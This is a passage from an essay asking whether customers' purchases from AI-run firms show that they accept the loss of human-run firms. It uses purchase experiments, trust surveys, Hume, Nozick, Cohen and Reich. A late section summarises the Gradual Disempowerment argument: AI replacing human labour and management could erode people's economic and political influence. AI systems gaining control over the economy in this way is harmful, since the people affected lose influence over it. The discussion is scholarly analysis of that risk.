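Destroying 36p cost a participant about 7p. Each participant made 13 such decisions, but the researchers carried out only one, so each decision cost about half a penny on average. That is a small amount, but more than survey respondents pay.

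People in similar experiments sometimes destroy money without any grievance, so we can't attribute the whole 36 per cent to AI. Those with a grievance may have objected to the bonus rather than the technology, because the counter was paid for work a machine had done. Someone could resent a colleague for this and still be glad to buy a cheaper loaf from an AI-run bakery.

Participants also gave harsher punishments to people who only said they hadn't used the model than to people whose non-use the researchers had recorded, apparently because they suspected the first group of lying. This result matters more for shops, because a bakery that puts "human-run" in its window might meet the same suspicion unless someone checks the claim.

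### What players paid for games

Better evidence about purchases comes from a market in simple computer games. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, asked participants to improve plain games, some similar to Tetris or Pong, by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For the competing games, a language model wrote a single set of instructions and sent it to the same agent, with no human involved.

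Buyers tried an improved game and the basic version it came from. They then said how much they would pay to play the improved version for at least a minute, under payment rules that rewarded honest answers. In the first study, they would pay an average of 47 cents for a game designed by AI alone and 37 cents for one designed by a person. In later studies, game developers, graphic designers and other professionals did better than amateurs, but buyers still paid less for their games than for the AI's.

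To find out whether buyers cared who had designed a game, the economists told only some of them. Across the studies, buyers who didn't know paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games and those who knew paid 6.0 cents more, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Buyers who weren't told who had designed the games couldn't tell. They gave the AI's games a 59 per cent chance of having a human designer, and the human-designed games 58 per cent. Buyers who were told remembered the designer correctly for 93 per cent of the games, so they hadn't overlooked the information. In one version, the economists also told buyers that the human designer would receive whatever they were willing to pay. Buyers still paid no more for human-designed games, though this comparison was less precise.

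This is good evidence for the man with the sales figures. Buyers knew what they were getting, so ignorance can't explain their choices, as some people said it did for eggs. Real money was at stake, and buyers still preferred the AI's games to those a person had worked on.

However, an AI agent had written the code for every game. Buyers chose between games made by a person working with AI and games made by AI alone, so they couldn't buy one made entirely by people. They also bought only about a minute of play, and no designer lost a career when they chose the AI's game. The economists didn't ask whether buyers would want a market with no human designers, so the experiment measured their preferences as consumers but not as citizens.

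### Why people might care how a thing was made

What people say they would do gives a very different impression from what they do. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9 per cent of respondents would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. But they didn't have to pay anything, and earlier surveys overstated what shoppers would spend on cage-free eggs.

Labels also change how people judge art. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people saw the same painting labelled as made by AI or by a human. Those who believed that AI had made it liked it less and rated it as less beautiful, less profound and worth less. Researchers have found similar effects for music and news headlines. They explain the difference by saying that people value the effort behind a work, its connection with its maker, and the experience of a human mind.

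This research doesn't necessarily conflict with the games market. Someone who buys a painting may want something a particular person struggled over, while someone who plays a falling-blocks game for a minute mostly wants to have fun. Most of the label studies in the review also measured ratings rather than payments.

The legal scholar Douglas Kysar defended this kind of concern in his 2004 article *Preferences for Processes*. He argued that shoppers care how a product was made, and that they may use their purchases to act on public concerns as well as private tastes. Regulators and trade lawyers often separate facts about a product, such as whether a toy is safe, from facts about its production, such as whether the factory mistreated its workers. Some of them think shoppers have no good reason to care about production if the finished goods are identical.

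If he is right, we shouldn't assume that a shopper who pays more for a human-made bowl is confused about its quality. She may think the potter's work has value in itself, or want potters to be able to earn a living.

Buyers can also care about a label because they treat it as a sign of quality. A traveller may avoid an AI-written guidebook only because she expects it to recommend restaurants that don't exist. The games experiment largely removed this reason, since buyers tried each game before they named a price. A label might have a larger effect on goods that people can't test in advance.

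### Trusting the chatbot but not the company

Some surveys show people approving of AI. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, from a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project, covers more than 6,000 people questioned in 70 countries over seven rounds. It found that 53 per cent expected AI to improve their community's well-being and 23 per cent expected it to make things worse. People were much less hopeful about jobs, and 55 per cent thought good jobs would become harder to find.

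The index also reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. This figure seems to come from two separate questions. Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes one round in which 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. Some people may have trusted both, so these totals show only that between 30 and 58 per cent trusted their chatbot but not elected officials.

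Trusting a chatbot's advice is also different from letting it decide. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. But CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reports that only 3.7 per cent were willing to let AI make the choice.

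Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) lists Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI, so the American surveys are a poor guide to what people in Malaysia or Thailand would accept.

About 55 per cent of people in the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys trusted chatbots, but only 34 per cent trusted AI companies. The questions differed slightly. According to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, one asked whether chatbots would act in people's best interests, and the other whether the companies would do what is right. But the 21-point gap is large for such a small difference in wording.

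It is hard to say how this would carry over to an AI-run firm. People may distrust AI companies because of the executives who run them, in which case some might prefer a firm without executives. Or they may distrust any business that tries to make money from them, including one run by an AI system.

### Who makes the decisions

None of these studies tested AI-run firms. The parents bid for an AI product, and the players bought AI-made games in a market that two economists had set up. Nobody chose between two firms that sold the same thing, one run by human managers and one by an AI system, so we don't know whether customers would pay more to buy from the human-run firm.

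The Rutgers survey comes closest, because it asked about decisions that managers make. For each of hiring, loans, parole and medical priority, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45 and 54 per cent said that AI should play no part. About three quarters wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and as many wanted employers to disclose when it evaluates workers.

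Most people would therefore object, at least in a survey, to an AI system that hires a town's bakers on its own. But they were answering as people whom such a decision might affect, not as customers who could save money on bread. Another 34 per cent would accept AI that helps with hiring as long as a person makes the final decision. A bakery that worked this way could use AI for most of its management and still be human-run, provided the person doesn't just approve whatever the system suggests.

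## Does buying from AI-run firms show that people accept the loss of human-run firms?

"Accept" has at least four meanings, and a shopper can accept the loss of human-run firms in one sense and not in another. Suppose the missing study found that most shoppers in the bakery town knew an AI system managed the cheaper shop and bought their bread there anyway. The man with the sales figures would say that they had accepted the loss, but they may have accepted it in only some of these senses.

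A shopper who buys from AI-run firms may prefer the loss of human-run firms, in that she would turn down a town of human-run firms with more expensive bread. She may judge the loss right, perhaps because poor families now spend less on food, even though she misses the old baker. She may have consented to it by doing something, such as signing an agreement, that gave other people permission to bring it about. Or she may only be putting up with it, as people put up with a neighbour's drumming.

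A shopper's purchase from an AI-run bakery is poor evidence that she prefers to lose the human-run ones, because she was only choosing a cheaper loaf. It is some evidence of her moral judgement. A pacifist would refuse a job in an arms factory even if the factory could easily hire somebody else, and a shopper who thought AI-run firms a great evil would probably avoid them for a similar reason. So a regular customer probably doesn't think it gravely wrong to shop there, though she may still think the town should never have let the other bakeries close.

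A customer who buys a sandwich from an AI-run shop has certainly consented to the sale, and can't complain the next day that the shop took her $2. Her purchase is also fairly good evidence that she is putting up with the loss of human-run firms, though she could buy the sandwich and still be collecting signatures against the shop.

### Hume's sleeping passenger

People who think the shoppers consented to the closures usually point out that the shoppers could have gone elsewhere. Philosophers once made the same argument about governments, claiming that anyone who stays in a country he could leave has tacitly agreed to obey its ruler. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying implies consent only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages can't really choose to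 leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep. The man doesn't freely consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, because he would drown if he left.

Once the last human-run bakery in a town has closed, residents can still bake at home or drive to another town, but anyone who buys bread locally has to buy it from an AI-run firm. Purchases made after the closure therefore can't show that residents agreed to it.

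Before the human-run shop closed, customers could refuse the AI-run shop by paying a little more. Those who bought from the AI-run shop consented to the purchase. To decide whether they also consented to losing the human-run shop, we would have to ask whether they knew that enough of these purchases would close it, and whether any one of them could have kept it open by shopping there instead.

Hume also distinguished being content with a change from having chosen it. In the English Revolution of 1688, he wrote, a majority of seven hundred people decided the succession for nearly ten million. He had no doubt that most of the population accepted the decision willingly, but they had no say in it, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit. A town could likewise be happy with its AI-run firms without having agreed to them.

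Hume thought the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The equivalent in the bakery town would be someone who moves there knowing that the last human-run firm has closed, and who could have afforded to live elsewhere. Her move is better evidence of consent than a lifelong resident's weekly bread purchase, though she may have come for a job and not thought much about the bakeries.

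### A quarter for Wilt Chamberlain

The philosopher Robert Nozick would not have required anyone's consent to the closure of human-run firms. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked readers to imagine a society where money is distributed in whatever way they think is just. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. Over a season, a million fans each drop a quarter into a box with his name on it, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has.

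Every fan was entitled to his quarter and gave it up willingly, and people who stayed home still had all their money. Nozick asked how the second distribution could be unjust if the first was just. To prevent the second, a government would have to keep stopping people from spending their money as they liked, or keep taking from people what others had chosen to give them.

His argument also applies to the bakeries. If the town's shoppers owned their money and the AI-run firms didn't lie or cheat, those firms grew by just means. The old baker had no right to his customers' business in the way he had a right to his ovens.

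The man with the sales figures makes a similar argument when he points out that nobody forced the shoppers to switch. But this kind of argument supports the claim that the result is just, and he concludes that people wanted it. On Nozick's view, Chamberlain's fortune would be just even if every one of the million fans hated to see anyone so rich.

Whether a result is just is a separate question from whether people want it. If every householder on a street paves his own front garden, the street's bleak look can be unwanted without being unjust. If a gang smashed the old bakery's ovens while most residents cheered, the gang would have wronged the baker even though those residents wanted the bakery closed.

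Nozick himself gave a reason to doubt that people choose the patterns their purchases create. Some egalitarians hoped that people would keep wealth equal by refusing payments that upset the balance. He replied that each person would need to know which of her actions would upset it, and that scattered strangers would have to coordinate their actions. If people know too little to preserve a pattern, we shouldn't assume that they meant to create the one that replaced it.

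In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977), the philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Nozick that a fan who will pay a quarter to watch Chamberlain isn't necessarily willing to make him rich. She may not have thought about the effect of a million such payments. One reason to limit how much anyone owns is that great wealth gives its owner power over other people, and fans who foresaw this might prefer to keep their more equal society and miss the game.

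Cohen also argued that the people who stayed at home lose something, because what someone can do with her money depends partly on what others have. When the old bakery closes, a loyal customer has as many dollars as before, but she can no longer spend them on bread from a human-run bakery.

Cohen considered a stricter principle, that free exchanges preserve justice if everyone would still have agreed to them knowing the results. This would rule out a case in which shoppers had no idea that human-run firms might disappear. But it would allow a case like Ashby's, where every shopper could know exactly what would happen, buy from the AI-run firms anyway and still vote to ban them. So even when shoppers foresee the result, their purchases don't show that they wanted it.

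1000-Word Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s “Wilt Chamberlain” Argument for Libertarianism* (2024) cites John Rawls alongside Cohen. Rawls argued that many separate agreements, each fair by itself, can together undermine the conditions that made them fair. A baker who takes a job under an AI manager while six other bakeries are hiring makes a fair bargain, but ten years later he may sign the same contract because he has nowhere else to work.

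Cohen made a related claim about workers under capitalism. In a passage quoted in On Work's *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, he describes people who face "a structure generated by a history of market transactions" and must work for somebody else. A defender of Nozick can answer that the baker has no right to a human boss, just as the old firm had no right to customers. That may be correct, but it again concerns what people are entitled to, not whether anyone wanted the change.

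### When a purchase would be good evidence

A purchase is evidence that someone accepts the loss only if people who accept it are more likely to buy than people who mind it. We can write this as a rule for updating the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{buys})}{P(\text{minds} \mid \text{buys})} = \frac{P(\text{accepts})}{P(\text{minds})} \times \frac{P(\text{buys} \mid \text{accepts})}{P(\text{buys} \mid \text{minds})}.$$

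The odds that a buyer accepts the loss of human-run firms equal the odds before we saw her buy from an AI-run firm, multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the probability that someone who accepts the loss would buy, divided by the probability that someone who doesn't accept it would buy.

Suppose that before we see a resident's receipt, we think she is as likely to accept the loss as to mind it. If 98 per cent of those who accept it and 90 per cent of those who mind it buy the cheap loaf, her purchase raises the chance that she accepts it from 50 per cent to 52. But if buying the loaf would by itself close the last human-run bakery, perhaps only 5 per cent of those who mind would buy it. Her purchase would then raise the chance to 95 per cent.

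Buying from an AI-run firm is good evidence that people accept the loss of human-run firms when those who object to that loss have few reasons to buy anyway. This is the case if buyers knew who ran the firm, could afford the alternative, foresaw the combined effect of everyone's purchases, could influence that effect, and could reverse it later. A further condition is that the purchases do no great harm to non-buyers, whose views can't be inferred from those purchases.

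We don't know how many of the town's shoppers knew who ran the firms. A shopper can't tell from a loaf who set its price, and an AI-run chain might put a friendly person in every branch who makes no decisions. Shoppers would probably find out over the years, but a shopper's purchases can count as evidence that she accepts the loss of human-run firms only from the time she knows.

Many residents could afford to keep buying from human-run firms. If a loaf costs $3 at a human-run bakery and $2 at an AI-run one, a household that buys four a week would spend an extra $208 a year at the human-run bakery. A well-off family would hardly notice that, so its switch to the AI-run bakery is some evidence that it accepts the loss of human-run firms. A family that runs out of money before payday might buy the cheaper loaf however much it minded the loss.

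In the first year, when ten human-run bakeries were open, hardly anyone would have imagined the last one closing. Once its owner taped a closing-down notice to the window, everyone who walked past could see that it was about to close. Purchases in those final weeks are much better evidence of whether people accepted the loss than purchases in the first year, though there were fewer of them.

The town example fails most clearly on influence, because an ordinary shopper has little effect on whether the old bakery survives. But if the council knew the bakery depended on its school bread contract with the town and gave that contract to an AI-run chain, that one purchase would be good evidence that the councillors accepted losing the bakery.

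A shopper who regrets switching to an AI-run bakery can return to her old one the following week if it is still open. Once it has closed, the owner sells the ovens and the staff find other jobs, so she has no human-run bakery to return to. From then on, sales figures will show every loaf in town coming from an AI-run firm, whether or not residents are happy with the change.

The purchases also harmed people who didn't make them. Suppose 7,000 residents switched and 3,000 stayed with the human-run firms until the end. The 3,000 lost those firms too, and some may have lost their jobs. Even if all 7,000 buyers accepted the loss, they couldn't accept it on behalf of the others. Nearly every purchase leaves somebody worse off in some way, so the condition has to concern large harms, and people will disagree about what counts as large.

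A much smaller group could meet all six conditions. Suppose twelve families hire a woman to run a bakery that serves only them. Replacing her with an AI system would save each family $200 a year, which none of them needs, and she already has another job to go to. They agree that any one family can bring back a human manager, then try the system for six months, and no family does so. Their purchases are strong evidence that they prefer the new arrangement, and they have also consented to it, because each family could have ended it. They might still disagree about whether a whole town should do the same.

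### The case that people accept the loss

Someone who cites sales figures can admit that purchases are weak evidence and still argue that people accept the change. Few of us could name the person who runs our supermarket, and many human-run firms have managers in another city whom customers never meet. If shoppers have never cared who made a firm's decisions, they lose nothing they valued when an AI system takes over. Their indifference can reasonably be called acceptance, though not enthusiasm.

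The savings matter too. If 10,000 households each save $208 a year on bread, the town has over $2 million a year to spend on other things. People aren't necessarily selfish or short-sighted if they value that money more than the way a bakery makes its decisions. Computer game buyers who knew which games AI alone had designed still paid more for them.

Shoppers who keep buying after nine of the old firms have closed also can't say, as early customers could, that they never imagined this would happen. If they had minded a great deal, they could have joined a campaign or offered the last baker a loan. Most people do nothing of the kind, so it is fair to ask how much they minded.

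The strongest evidence would come from politics. Suppose the town could legally limit AI-run firms but, over several elections, no candidate proposes it. Suppose also that councils don't limit such firms in 90 per cent of towns that accept them and 30 per cent of towns that object. Starting from even odds, the council's inaction raises the chance that the town accepts the firms to 75 per cent. This inaction is weaker evidence than a clear vote, which also has faults, but much stronger evidence than a purchase.

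People have restricted markets before when they cared enough. Robert Reich, US secretary of labor under President Clinton, gave examples in Carnegie Council's *Supercapitalism* (2007), a talk about his book of the same name. Americans passed laws against child labour and for overtime pay, although these raised prices for them as shoppers. In Reich's view, they had in effect agreed to the higher prices. If so, people who decline to pass a similar law about AI-run firms may have decided that keeping firms human-run isn't worth higher prices.

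### Reich's divided shopper

Reich himself argued instead that each of us is both a consumer and investor who wants the best deal and a citizen who worries about low wages and dying high streets. On Fresh Air, he said the citizen's side of his mind was unhappy that his local independent bookshop had closed for lack of business, while the other side was pleased with how his retirement savings were doing.

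*The Paradox of Supercapitalism* (Reich 2008), a reprint of the book's introductory chapter, applies this to Wal-Mart. The chain's prices were good for its customers, but many of them were appalled by its pay and its effect on local shops. Reich doesn't blame its executives, who he thinks were doing what the rules rewarded. He wants citizens to change those rules, for example by making it easier to form unions or using planning law to protect small shops. He says he would give up some of his own good deals "as long as I knew everyone else was, too".

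That sounds like someone in Sen's assurance problem, but a cashier at Wal-Mart couldn't have learned it from what was in his basket.

Reich gives trade unions as an example of something that shoppers helped to shrink without meaning to. He told the Carnegie Council audience that 35 per cent of American workers belonged to a union in 1955, compared with under 8 per cent of private-sector workers in 2007. He thought this happened mainly because consumers and investors had found better deals, often from non-union firms. Someone who bought a foreign car because it was cheaper contributed a little to the decline, whatever she thought of unions.

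Reich also gives a reason to be careful about treating political silence as acceptance. He argues that companies that compete harder for customers also compete harder in Washington, and that their lobbying drowns out citizens. He told the Carnegie Council that the city had 7,000 lobbyists in 1975 and nearly 60,000 by 2007. A question-and-answer page from his publisher, Penguin Random House, gives lower figures, from 5,500 to over 32,000 in about twenty-five years, but both counts show a steep increase. According to the book's introduction, the share of Americans who felt that public officials didn't care much what people like them thought rose from 36 per cent in 1964 to more than 60 per cent by 2000.

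If he is right, a town may leave AI-run firms alone because its residents have given up on politics. Suppose that councils in towns that object to the loss of human-run firms would now do nothing 70 per cent of the time instead of 30. If a council did nothing, the probability that its town accepts the loss would then rise from 50 per cent to only 56.

Residents may also misread one another. Hume noticed that a usurper can survive even when his own helpers wish for his fall, because none of them knows what the others want. Similarly, a resident who sees a queue outside the AI-run bakery may conclude that she alone misses the old one, even though half the people in the queue miss it too and assume that she doesn't.

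Ben-Ami (2008), in *Sacrifice disguised as democracy*, complains that Reich wants to push people into accepting lower living standards. The complaint is fair about the cost, since Reich admits that his reforms would probably raise prices and told the Carnegie Council that Wal-Mart was a boon to people on low incomes. The political theorist Benjamin Barber, in *Benjamin Barber on ‘Supercapitalism’*, recalls Reich's observation that consumers like the idea of social responsibility but won't pay for it. Someone who defends the sales figures will say that this settles what people really want, but Reich would reply that it shows only that they won't pay for it as individual shoppers.

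He hasn't shown that shoppers would pay the higher price together, though. As he says, most of us surely value our high streets and want stable jobs, but we also value cheap goods. His divided shopper might choose the cheap goods even if she knew everyone else would accept the higher price.

### An economy that needs people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a different doubt, about whether purchases will keep giving people much control over the economy. It argues that people keep an economy serving human needs partly through deliberate efforts, such as boycotts and strikes, but more importantly because firms need human workers. Firms pay wages, workers spend the money, and other firms make what they want to buy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent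 for over a century.

If AI systems replace most human labour, workers will receive a smaller share of the economy's money and so account for less of its spending. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version in which people still grow richer but lose influence. As an invented example, suppose an economy grows from 100 to 500 while households' spending doubles from 70 to 140. Households can buy twice as much as before, but their purchases now direct 28 per cent of the economy instead of 70. People might welcome each step and notice the loss of influence only when their purchases no longer counted for much. In a harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities.

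Losing human-run firms wouldn't by itself bring this about. An AI-run bakery that employs human bakers still pays wages, and its owners may be local people. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to affect both labour and management. As AI systems get better at choosing suppliers and investments, a firm that insists on close human oversight may fall behind its rivals.

This creates a further problem for anyone arguing from the sales figures. The owner of the old bakery might hand its management to an AI system to keep up with his competitors, but keep the same sign and the same woman at the till. The town could then lose its last human-run firm without any customer changing where she shops. Customers' receipts would look the same before and after, so they couldn't show that anyone had accepted the loss.

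Kulveit and colleagues say that a government that taxes mostly AI profits needs its citizens' work less, and so has less reason to listen to them. Companies that have grown rich by replacing people can also use the money to influence policy and public opinion. If both happened, residents who waited to see how they liked an economy of AI-run firms might find it harder to vote against it later.

This argument concerns what could happen, and it depends on how capable AI becomes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress slowed, AI systems might run many firms but still need many human workers, whose wages would keep them important as customers. Governments could also tax AI firms and give the money to households. And if people did lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear,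 that wouldn't show they had objected to the firms along the way, since they might have liked every one.

### From doubt about acceptance to a ban

Buying from an AI-run firm is only weak evidence that the buyer accepts the loss of human-run firms, but that doesn't mean she rejects it. If a purchase raises the probability that she accepts the loss from 50 per cent to 52, we should still think it about as likely as not that she does. She may also have no view at all, just as a bank's customer may never have wondered who runs it.

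The same doubts apply to human-run firms. When they were the only firms in town, every resident bought from them, but nobody asked residents whether they preferred an economy run by human managers, and their purchases didn't show that they did. If a lack of proven acceptance were enough reason to reject AI-run firms, it would also have been enough to reject human-run firms and the supermarkets that replaced many small grocers.

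Hume thought a government could be legitimate without the people's consent. He called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation a government could have, but added that since it was so rare, there had to be others. A defender of AI-run firms could similarly give up the claim that people agreed to them and point to the cheap bread, or to the shoppers' right to spend their money as they please. These may be good defences, and neither depends on what the residents think of the outcome.

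A ban would need its own justification. Its supporters would have to show what people lose when the last human-run firm closes, and that avoiding this loss is worth the higher prices, including to the families who can least afford them. They would also have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough. For example, the council could require each shop to display who makes its decisions, or reserve the school bread contract for a human-run bakery, and then see how many customers returned to human-run shops.
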